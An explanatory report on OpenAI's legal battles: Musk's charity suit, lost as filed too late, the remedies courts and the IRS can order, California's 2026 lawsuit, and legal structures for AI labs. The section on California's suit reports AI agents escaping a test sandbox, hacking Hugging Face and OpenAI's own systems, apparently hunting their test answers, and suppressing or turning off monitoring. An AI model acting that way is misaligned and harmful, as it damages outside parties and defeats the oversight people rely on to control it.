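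Similar documents concerned Microsoft. In March 2018, after Altman shared plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". In 2022, Altman shared a restructuring plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control in order to "mitigate private benefit risk". Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had promised in each contract that it was not breaking any obligation to anyone. The judge thought a jury should decide what Microsoft knew.

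OpenAI's last argument was that Musk had sued too late. The two sides disagreed about when he should have discovered what OpenAI was doing, and at this stage the judge had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so that question went to trial too.

### The trial

The trial took three weeks in April and May 2026. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had demanded control, tried to merge the lab into Tesla, and left when his co-founders refused.

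The nine jurors only advised the judge (Michigan Public, 2026). Breach of trust and unjust enrichment come from equity, a branch of law in which judges traditionally decide the facts themselves and have wide discretion over the remedy.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims were filed too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the judge had begun hearing evidence about remedies while the jury deliberated, and that Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the judge's clerk interrupted to announce a verdict. The judge accepted it that day and confirmed it in a written order on 20 May. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

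Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". She had refused in January to dismiss the same claims for being filed too late, because at that stage she had to give Musk the benefit of every doubt. After the trial, she could decide whom to believe.

### Why the claims were too late

A plaintiff has three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Counting these limitation periods back from the day Musk sued gives the cut-off dates that The American Bazaar reported. Microsoft's cut-off date is different because Musk didn't add the company to the case until November 2024.

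| Claim | Period | Date of the claim | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Under California's discovery rule, the limitations period starts when the plaintiff discovers the facts or has reason to discover them, which can be later than the day of the wrong. Musk would therefore have been in time if he had learned of the breach in 2023, as he claimed, and had no good reason to suspect it before the cut-off dates.

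By August 2021, though, he knew a good deal:

- In 2017 he began to suspect that he was being "swindled", as he later testified, and stopped his quarterly payments.
- In August 2018 Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary. Musk didn't reply.
- In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement. Musk asked him to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.
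- In July 2019 Microsoft publicly announced that it was investing $1 billion.
- In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

The jury gave no reasons, so we can't tell which of these it found decisive. The 2020 post looks the hardest for Musk to explain, because he wrote it almost four years before he sued, and a donor who believes that a company has captured his charity has good reason to ask questions.

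Musk answered that he had known about the subsidiary but not the full extent of the arrangement. Altman told him in March 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". According to the order on FindLaw, there is no sign that Altman told him about the transfer of all OpenAI's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit, or that investors could collect "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in what was left. A donor who read only the public announcement could reasonably have thought the arrangement much more modest.

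#### Drifting away from a purpose

Musk also argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, so that no single event before 2023 revealed the breach. The caps on Microsoft's profits illustrate his point. Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in 2019 entitled it to at most $20 billion. It invested another $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion more, and another $10 billion in 2023 for up to $60 billion more. These add up to the $92 billion that the press had reported as Microsoft's cap. But the $60 billion was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, doubling in about four years, so Microsoft's old claim could have grown far beyond $92 billion.

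Musk's side argued that the profit caps stopped having any real effect with the 2023 deal. OpenAI pointed to 2019, when it created the for-profit. Both dates are defensible, because OpenAI took many steps and could justify each one as a modest extension of the last.

It is therefore hard for a donor to know when to sue. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in control, that it would receive everything above the caps, and that he was complaining about something that hadn't happened. He waited until the change was obvious, and by then he was too late. When a charity's purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity, it may never be certain that a breach has occurred.

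A plaintiff who waits too long to sue over early conduct can sometimes still sue over later conduct. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a customer said that a copier company had overcharged him for years. California's Supreme Court let him sue over the recent charges, even though he had noticed the first ones too long ago, because each new charge started its own limitation period. If a court applied the same rule to a charity's conduct, a donor could still challenge the latest restructuring, but he probably couldn't undo the 2019 transfers that made the later steps possible.

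### Questions the jury never reached

The jurors had instructions to stop if they found that a claim was filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. They therefore didn't decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly.

The jury also did not rule on OpenAI's defence of unclean hands, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Under this doctrine, a court may refuse a remedy to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the matter. OpenAI said Musk had done so by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

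The jury found that Musk sued too late, which is consistent with either side's account, but both sides have claimed that the verdict shows more. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts" and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, only when they had done it.

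### A competitor's lawsuit

Savitt also argued that the time limit had served its purpose, because Musk had held back his claims to use against a company he couldn't beat in the market. Savitt told the jury in his opening statement that it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor" (TIME, 2026). Musk had started his own lab, xAI, in 2023 and sued the following year.

This argument has some merit. A rival gains from the delay and legal costs a lawsuit imposes on the defendant, even if the rival loses, and it can sue when that will do the most damage, for instance just before a stock-market listing. A fairly short limitation period makes such timing harder. Musk's behaviour also made it difficult to see him as a guardian of the nonprofit. He had once proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow", and during the case he bid for OpenAI's assets, which the judge said weakened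 his claim that a change of ownership would do irreparable harm.

Musk's claims could be true even if his motives were bad. In 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers treated his reasons for suing as separate from whether OpenAI was keeping to its charitable purpose. Any damages were supposed to go to charity. Without his lawsuit, the public would probably never have read Brockman's notes or learned how high the profit caps were. Few other donors could have paid for such a case.

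### A slow breach

The opposite reading is that OpenAI escaped a ruling on its conduct because it changed slowly. Musk said this would set a "precedent to loot charities". *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, makes the point more calmly, calling a limitation verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose".

Musk's case is imperfect evidence for this worry because he was unusually well informed. He had co-chaired OpenAI and received its draft terms, and people close to him kept him up to date. An ordinary donor who had seen only press releases would have had a stronger argument for starting the time limit later, but far less evidence and money to sue with. People who know enough to prove a slow breach are likely to have known about it early, so the time limit is more likely to bar their claims.

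The lesson for insiders and large donors is to act early. They can get the terms of their gift in writing and object in writing when the charity first departs from those terms. They can also ask the charity to sign a tolling agreement, which suspends the limitation period while the two sides talk. Musk ignored the terms Altman sent him in 2018, when a lawyer's letter might have got him a clear answer.

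### The attorney general's longer deadline

Musk's cut-off dates would not bind California's attorney general, who has ten years to sue under Government Code section 12596. He could challenge the 2019 restructuring and, until early 2033, decisions connected with Microsoft's January 2023 investment. The jury's finding would not bar such a suit, because it was about what Musk knew.

The longer period may not apply to a claim against an outsider such as Microsoft, since the section concerns charities, their directors and people who hold charitable property. Bonta's promise not to object to the 2025 restructuring could also make it harder for him to sue. Even before the deadline passes, a claim gets weaker as new investors buy shares, employees leave, and a judge becomes less willing to break up the company.

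Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about directors' duties, decides whether a suit is too late by asking whether the plaintiff delayed unreasonably. It usually treats three years as a guide, not a strict deadline. It's less clear how firmly the court would apply that guide to Delaware's attorney general.

### The appeal

Musk immediately announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not yet do so, because a party normally has to wait for a final judgment on the whole case, and his competition claims were still pending. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims. When Mondaq reported on the case some time after 10 August 2026, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes an appeal in a different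 case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

If the appeal goes ahead, Musk will have a hard time winning. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and when a plaintiff should have discovered an alleged wrong is largely a question of fact. He would do better to argue that the judge applied the wrong legal test for when the limitations period starts. Even if he won, the Ninth Circuit would probably send the case back without deciding whether OpenAI had breached a trust. Law professor Shubha Ghosh said of the substantive issues that it is "not quite clear whether we ever will get to see them" (Syracuse University College of Law, *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*).

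The two sides may also settle. On 1 July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, as mediator and told both sides to send people with authority to settle, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. The mediation covers every claim that has not reached final judgment, including those about the charity. The talks are confidential, and Musk can bargain with his competition claims and OpenAI with its counterclaims against him. Musk could give up the appeal in return for terms that help xAI but not the charity.

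## What courts, attorneys general and tax authorities can order

The verdict in Musk's case interrupted the hearing on remedies, so nobody learned what Gonzalez Rogers would have ordered if Musk had won. When a court finds a breach of charitable duty, the remedies it can order range from a set of accounts to closing the charity. The IRS can also impose its own penalties. Many of these measures hurt the charity, even though it was the victim of the breach.

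### Court orders, from mildest to most severe

California Government Code section 12591 lets the state's attorney general go to court to enforce its charity laws, and California judges can also use their general powers over trusts. Delaware's Court of Chancery has similar powers.

#### An accounting

Directors who have to give an accounting must show the court what money and property they received and what they did with it. Judges have long required this of people who manage property for others.

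The Bishop Estate holds land that a Hawaiian princess left to pay for schools, and by the 1990s it was one of the richest charities in the United States. Its trustees filed regular accounts with a Hawaii state court. In 1997 a lawyer the court had appointed to examine the accounts reported that the trustees had set aside hundreds of millions of dollars of income instead of spending it on education.

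An accounting requires staff time and lawyers' fees, and at an AI lab it could expose commercial secrets to rivals unless the judge sealed parts of it. It might still be worthwhile at the OpenAI Foundation, because it could reveal the total of the old capped claims, which neither state published.

#### An injunction

Courts can order someone to act or to stop, using their general powers and sometimes a specific statute. The Milton Hershey School Trust in Pennsylvania, which pays for a school for children in need, controls the Hershey chocolate company much as the Foundation controls OpenAI Group. In 2002 its trustees looked for a buyer for the company to diversify the trust's investments. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block a sale because it might harm the town of Hershey. The trustees then turned down an offer of about $12.5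 billion.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimated that stopping the sale cost the trust roughly $850 million. The estimate is based on share-price movements, which don't measure the value of the town's jobs, but the trust existed mainly for the children. An injunction that froze one of OpenAI's funding rounds could similarly cost its charity money, even if the judge later decided the round was lawful.

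#### Cancelling a transaction

A court can cancel a deal that directors made disloyally, particularly if one of them had a stake in the other party. In *Gilbert v. McLeod Infirmary* (1951), the Supreme Court of South Carolina set aside a hospital charity's sale of property to a company in which one of the hospital's trustees had an interest.

When a court cancels a transaction, each side normally has to give back what it received. That is very hard after a company has changed its whole structure, though fairly easy after the sale of a building. If a court cancelled OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the Foundation would recover its old claim to everything above the profit caps, but it would lose its 26% stake and its warrant. Investors who had since paid billions for ordinary shares would want their money back, and courts tend to protect outsiders who paid a fair price without knowing of a breach.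 A judge would be much more willing to cancel a single contract, such as one with a supplier that a director partly owned.

#### Repayment by directors

Disloyal directors may have to hand over their profits and repay the charity's losses. For charities formed in California, section 5233 lets a court take a self-dealing director's profits, order the return of property and award punitive damages for fraud. Delaware allows a corporation to excuse its directors from paying damages for careless mistakes, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

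New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, and its longtime leader Wayne LaPierre under the state's charity law. In 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had cost the organisation $5.4 million, largely through personal spending. He had repaid about $1 million and still owed more than $4 million.

The NRA got that money only after three and a half years of litigation, and it had to pay its own lawyers throughout. A charity often pays its directors' legal bills too, at least until a court finds them dishonest. The fear of personal liability can also deter good people from joining a board. Repayment works only if the person has the money. No ordinary director could cover a loss of $20 billion, although an insider who had wrongly acquired shares in a successful lab might still have them to return.

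#### Removal of directors

Under section 5223, California's attorney general or a fellow director can ask a court to remove a charity's director for fraud, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty. The corresponding Delaware statute is narrower. It requires an earlier conviction or a judgment that the director was disloyal, and it lets the corporation or a shareholder make the request. A California court might hesitate to apply section 5223 to a Delaware charity like the OpenAI Foundation, so an attorney general seeking to remove its directors would probably rely on the Court of Chancery's general powers.

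The Bishop Estate's trustees had been paying themselves up to about $1 million a year each. The IRS threatened to revoke the estate's tax exemption unless they left, and in May 1999 state judges put interim trustees in charge. The estate kept its exemption and its schools stayed open.

Replacing a frontier lab's board would be riskier. The new directors would know less about the models than the ones they replaced, and the staff might threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. But the present directors are unlikely to remove themselves.

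#### Transfer to another charity

If a charity can't or won't serve its purpose, a court can appoint a new trustee or move the assets to a charity that will. When the original purpose has become impossible or impractical, the doctrine of *cy pres* (from the French for "as near as possible") lets the court choose a similar purpose.

Beryl Buck left oil shares for charitable work in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco, and the San Francisco Foundation managed the fund. The shares turned out to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1984 the foundation asked a court for permission to spend some of the income in poorer counties nearby, and the state's attorney general opposed it. The foundation gave up during the trial in 1986 and resigned as trustee, and the fund went to a new charity, the Marin Community Foundation. The outcome protected Buck's purpose, although by most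 standards the money would have done more good elsewhere.

Four decades later, the San Francisco Foundation was part of the coalition that asked Bonta to move the value of OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. The foundation's chief executive, Fred Blackwell, argued in *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that OpenAI could not "walk away from its obligation to serve the public good".

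A court could go further and transfer the Class N shares to a charity with an independent board. Of the severe remedies, this one seems to fit OpenAI best, because it would change who controls the company without breaking it up. But the new charity would need people who could supervise a frontier lab, and investors' contracts might let them object to a change of control.

#### Dissolution

The most drastic order ends the charity's legal existence. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. California could try to stop a Delaware charity from operating in the state, but it couldn't dissolve the charity.

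Donald Trump's foundation agreed to dissolve after New York's attorney general sued it. In 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million for misusing the foundation, and that money went to other charities along with the foundation's remaining funds of about $1.8 million. The foundation had no staff and ran no programmes, so the public lost very little when it closed. The attorney general's office also tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association, but in 2022 a judge refused to consider dissolution. He thought the alleged harm was mainly to the organisation and its members, and that milder orders could address it.

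If the OpenAI Foundation were dissolved, its shares would have to go to another charity. If the Class N rights lapsed during that transfer, the investors would take control of the company. An enforcer would therefore have to settle what happens to those rights before asking for dissolution.

### The IRS's penalties

#### Taxing the insider

Until 1996, when an insider took too much from a charity, the IRS could do little except revoke the charity's tax exemption. Congress then added section 4958 to the tax code, which imposes a penalty tax on the insider instead. The law covers anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years.

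Suppose a charity buys a company from one of its directors for $30 million, but the company is worth only $20 million. The director has received an excess benefit of $10 million.

1. He owes a tax of 25%, or $2.5 million.
2. He must also correct the transaction by returning the $10 million to the charity with interest.
3. If he doesn't correct it within the time allowed, he owes a further tax of 200%, or $20 million.

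If he corrects the deal in time, it costs him $2.5 million plus the interest. If he doesn't, he owes $22.5 million in tax, more than twice what he gained. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can owe 10% of the excess, up to a combined $20,000 per deal.

The taxes go to the Treasury, so the charity benefits only if the insider repays it to avoid the 200% tax. Anyone who can afford to repay should have a strong incentive to do so.

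The rule applies to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a public charity. It's less clear whether it applies to deals made by OpenAI Group, such as a contract with a supplier in which a director holds shares. Benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls also count, but the regulations define control as more than half of the stock by votes or by value. The Foundation has about a quarter by value, though its Class N shares let it choose every director, so whether it has control under this definition is open to argument.

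The IRS also has to prove what the property was worth. In *Caracci v. Commissioner*, a Mississippi family had turned its nonprofit home-nursing agencies into for-profit companies that it owned. The Tax Court decided in 2002 that the agencies were worth about $5 million more than the family had given for them, and upheld the penalty taxes. Four years later a federal appeals court threw out the taxes because it found the IRS's valuation badly flawed. Valuing a frontier lab, with a warrant and old capped claims attached, would give the IRS's opponents far more to dispute than valuing small agencies that had been losing money.

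#### Revoking the exemption

A charity that fails the tests for exemption, including the one on private benefit, can lose its exempt status. It then pays income tax like any company, and donors can't deduct new gifts. When insiders' misconduct causes the loss, the charity pays the tax and the insiders may keep what they took.

The OpenAI Foundation has few donors to lose if its tax exemption is revoked, but it plans to fund its grants by selling shares, and it would owe tax on the gains. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax on a $10 billion gain would be $2.1 billion, about twice the value of the grants it approved in the eight months to December 2026. That money would otherwise have gone to patients and researchers, who have no say in how the company behaves.

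Revoking a charity's tax exemption also doesn't force it to change. Bob Jones University, a Christian university in South Carolina, lost its exemption because of racially discriminatory rules, including a ban on interracial dating. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation in 1983, but the university kept the ban until 2000.

In *Caracci* the Tax Court refused to let the IRS revoke the agencies' exemptions on top of the penalty taxes, partly because keeping the exemptions would let the family correct the transaction by returning the assets. Threatening revocation can help, as it did at the Bishop Estate, but the IRS loses most of its influence once it revokes the exemption.

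#### How often the IRS acts

The IRS rarely examines exempt organisations. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the share examined had fallen from 0.81% in 2011 to 0.71% in 2013. At the 2013 rate, an organisation would be examined about once every 140 years on average, although the IRS chooses its cases and could examine a famous lab much sooner.

Most organisations that lose their tax exemption lose it automatically because they have not filed returns for three years. The first list of these organisations, in 2011, included about 275,000, many of which had probably stopped operating.

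### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. It was the first case by any state over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

#### The Hugging Face attack

An AI agent is software that uses a model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 and on a more capable, unreleased model. The tests were supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet.

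After the agents got out, about 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 separate actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The Associated Press reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Fifteen states had written to OpenAI about the attack in August. Their letter, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026), cited Hugging Face's finding that the agents had also taken over an infrastructure provider's system and launched the attack from there.

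Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the answers to their own test. They opened five customer datasets but didn't affect other customers' models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The damage was therefore modest, and Bonta's case rests largely on what the agents could do in future. He alleges that they could threaten any service that depends on a computer or the internet.

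#### Over 80 losses of control

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

IBTimes UK pointed out that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but others were clearly serious. In June 2026, an agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator-level access.

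The number of undisclosed incidents matters most to the allegation that OpenAI misled people. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. A judge may want to know how many of the incidents OpenAI already knew about when it wrote that.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that California was singling out the company over a problem all the major AI labs had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards.

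Other labs' agents have also escaped from tests, so he has a point about the industry. That isn't much of a legal defence, because a company can break the law even if its competitors do the same. It could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the time, but Bonta can answer that OpenAI had promised the public more than that.

Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about how OpenAI responded to the investigation. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen heavily edited messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed his office several times and hasn't found another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).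 A judge could settle most of this by comparing the subpoena with what OpenAI handed over.

#### The two claims

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents entered other people's systems without permission and that the company misled customers about its safety practices, which it had said included secure sandboxes and constant monitoring. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

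A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. States have traditionally brought public nuisance claims over problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on connected computers, and that this danger outweighs the value of testing unsafely.

California's courts have allowed nuisance claims against products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order that three companies pay to remove old lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. They eventually settled for $305 million. But the lead paint was still on the walls, so a judge could identify what had to be removed. OpenAI can argue that the Hugging Face attack is over and that any future attack is speculative. Bonta's best response is to point to the other incidents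 on his list.

#### Why the state left charity law out

California Attorney General Bonta supervises the Foundation as a charity and has a 2025 agreement with it about safety, but he sued it under laws that apply to businesses generally. The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, and no charity law. Bonta opens by describing the defendants together as "a leading artificial intelligence business", and he accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies and assurances. The opening paragraphs mention neither the charitable purpose nor the 2025 agreement. The state could still use the agreement as evidence, but neither of the two claims depends on it.

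In October 2025 the California Attorney General said the concessions he had won from OpenAI would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", but thirteen months later he accused the company of putting growth first.

The simplest explanation is that the consumer claim is much easier to prove. The state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not that anyone meant to deceive. In a charity case, it would have to overcome the presumption that the Foundation's directors acted properly.

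The Unfair Competition Law also applies directly to OpenAI Group, which ran the tests, but a claim under the 2025 agreement would have to go through the Foundation. The agreement doesn't specify how to contain or monitor an agent.

Bonta may also have wanted a case he could bring against other AI companies. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, he was watching whether the wider AI industry complied with consumer, privacy and other state laws. No charity controls Anthropic or xAI, so a ruling on OpenAI's charitable purpose would not apply to them. Florida had already combined consumer and nuisance claims in a June 2026 case over ChatGPT's effects on users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names the Foundation as a defendant.

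Bonta may also have wanted to avoid questions about whether he should have approved the restructuring at all, which he would invite by claiming that OpenAI had broken the 2025 agreement. This is speculation, and the practical reasons are enough to explain his choice.

The drawback of this choice is that a judge can decide these two claims without deciding what "benefits all of humanity" requires or whether the Safety and Security Committee did its job, and can't use them to remove the Foundation's directors. Campaigners had asked Bonta for more. The Economic Security Project describes a letter in which a coalition asked him to commission an independent valuation of the charity's assets before OpenAI goes public and to check whether the Foundation was keeping to the agreement.

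Bonta could still bring a charity case later, since he has ten years to file one. But California doesn't let a plaintiff split one claim between two lawsuits, so OpenAI would argue that he should have raised everything in one lawsuit. He would have to show that the later case was about a different harm, such as the misuse of charitable assets.

#### Counting the violations

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation and both defendants are liable for all of them, the penalties come to:

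80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI had closed a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion that same month, so such a penalty would have little effect on it. But the law doesn't define a violation, and courts have counted violations in very different ways. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation per person who had heard the salesmen's false statements, however many statements each person heard. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court counted misleading leaflets and other communications about pelvic implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications, for a total of $302 million.

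| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action taken in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A customer who received a misleading safety statement | 1 million (assumed) | $5 billion |

The last row shows why the claim about misleading statements could matter more than the one about hacking. But $2,500 is a maximum, and the judge must consider how serious and persistent the conduct was and what the defendant can afford. The constitution also forbids excessive fines. A court would also want evidence that customers had received the statements.

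The Foundation might escape the penalties. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court held that a defendant is liable for unfair competition only if it took part in the practice or controlled it, so owning shares isn't enough. The state could argue that the Safety and Security Committee's power over development gave the Foundation control, in which case the 2025 agreement might become important evidence after all. But if the charity had to pay half of $5 billion, the penalty would take money away from medical research, which also benefits the public.

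The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits it made through the alleged violations. That sum could in theory be large, but it would be hard to calculate because OpenAI wasn't selling the experimental model that took part in the attack.

#### Why an injunction matters more

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test its models safely. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that this would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI has promised both, but it can abandon its promises. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, the training pause OpenAI announced on 25 September ended on 1 October. Nobody outside the company had to agree that it was safe to resume. Under an injunction, OpenAI would have to ask the judge before dropping a safeguard.

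To be enforceable, an order has to be specific. "Test your models safely" would start a new dispute every month. A useful order might require OpenAI to:

- keep dangerous tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet;
- have people, as well as other AI systems, watch the agents' activity;
- report every escape to the state within a fixed number of days;
- pay an independent engineer to check all this and report to the court.

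The Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI found its internal agents suppressing monitoring alerts and turning monitoring off. An order that only required monitoring software would therefore not solve the problem. A badly written order could also do harm by locking in today's methods or discouraging tests that find dangerous abilities before release. This is a risk because judges aren't engineers and models change faster than most cases move.

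Breaking an injunction on purpose can cost up to $6,000 a day for each continuing violation, or about $2.2 million a year. That wouldn't worry OpenAI much either. The judge can also hold the company or its executives in contempt and make the order stricter.

The state may be able to get an injunction before trial. When a public authority seeks an injunction under a statute that provides for one and shows that it will probably win, California's courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. This presumption did not help Musk, who sued as a private plaintiff. California used it in 2020 against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, over their treatment of drivers as contractors, and won a preliminary injunction about three months after suing. The companies and their allies then spent around $200 million on a successful ballot measure, so the order never took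 effect. OpenAI has the money to try a similar ballot campaign.

#### A further penalty under the AI safety law

California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53. In Fortune (2026), a watchdog, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had already broken this law when it released an earlier coding model that February, which OpenAI disputes. The state may have grounds to add an SB 53 claim if it can prove that OpenAI ignored its own Preparedness Framework.

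#### Where the case stands

Bonta promoted the lawsuit in his newsletter on 22 November 2026, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The lawsuit had been filed six days earlier, and no judge had ruled on any of it. OpenAI will probably next ask the court to dismiss one or both claims, and the nuisance claim is more vulnerable because it is more unusual.

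If the case survives, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". It might also show what the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes, which is evidence a charity case would need. A settlement with California could keep those records private, but OpenAI would still have to preserve the evidence, because the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry and the 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in August have demanded that it keep its records of the attack.

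## Choosing a legal structure for a new lab

An attorney general who sues a lab has to work with the documents its founders wrote years earlier. Someone starting or funding a lab now can write better documents, but every promise that outsiders can enforce leaves the lab with less money or less freedom.

Four legal forms are realistic: a charity alone, a charity that controls a company, a PBC alone, and a PBC that shares power with a purpose trust, as Anthropic does. A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim rather than for named people.

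| Form | Who can change the purpose | Who can sue over it | Capital | When staff and investors object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity alone | Its directors, unless the founding document requires someone else's consent | Attorney general, directors, donors who reserved the right | Gifts, grants, loans and fees | It has no investors, but staff and donors can leave |
| Charity controlling a company | The charity's directors | The same people; large shareholders too if the company is a PBC | Shares in the company | The charity can outvote investors but can't make staff stay |
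| PBC with a purpose trust | The board and stockholders; enough stockholders can also change the trust | Large shareholders; anyone the trust agreement names | Shares | A large enough majority can overrule the trustees |
| PBC alone | The board and a majority of the votes | Large shareholders | Shares | Whoever holds most of the votes wins |

### A charity without a commercial arm

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, in 2014. Ai2 has spun off several startups but has no investors of its own. It publishes its Olmo language models along with the training data and code, which is roughly what OpenAI told the IRS it would do with its research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched another nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

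The directors of a charity without a commercial arm have no shareholders to satisfy, so it's easier to tell when they neglect its purpose. But finding someone with the right to sue is as hard as it is for any other charity. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter adds one protection by forbidding a nonprofit to merge with a PBC, though a nonprofit can still create a company and move its work there. OpenAI was a charity without a commercial arm until 2019, when its directors created one.

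LawZero started with about $30 million. In August 2025 Ai2 won $152 million for five years of work on open models, $75 million of it from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was about 800 times as large as Ai2's award. Neither nonprofit can afford to train the most capable models, but that matters only if its purpose requires them. A donor who wants safety research or open scientific tools should probably choose this form.

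Staff who disagree with the board can leave for a company that offers equity. A large donor who threatens to stop giving has much the same influence as an investor, and charity law doesn't require donors to keep giving. Ai2, for example, depended mainly on Allen and, after his death in 2018, on his estate.

### A charity that controls a company

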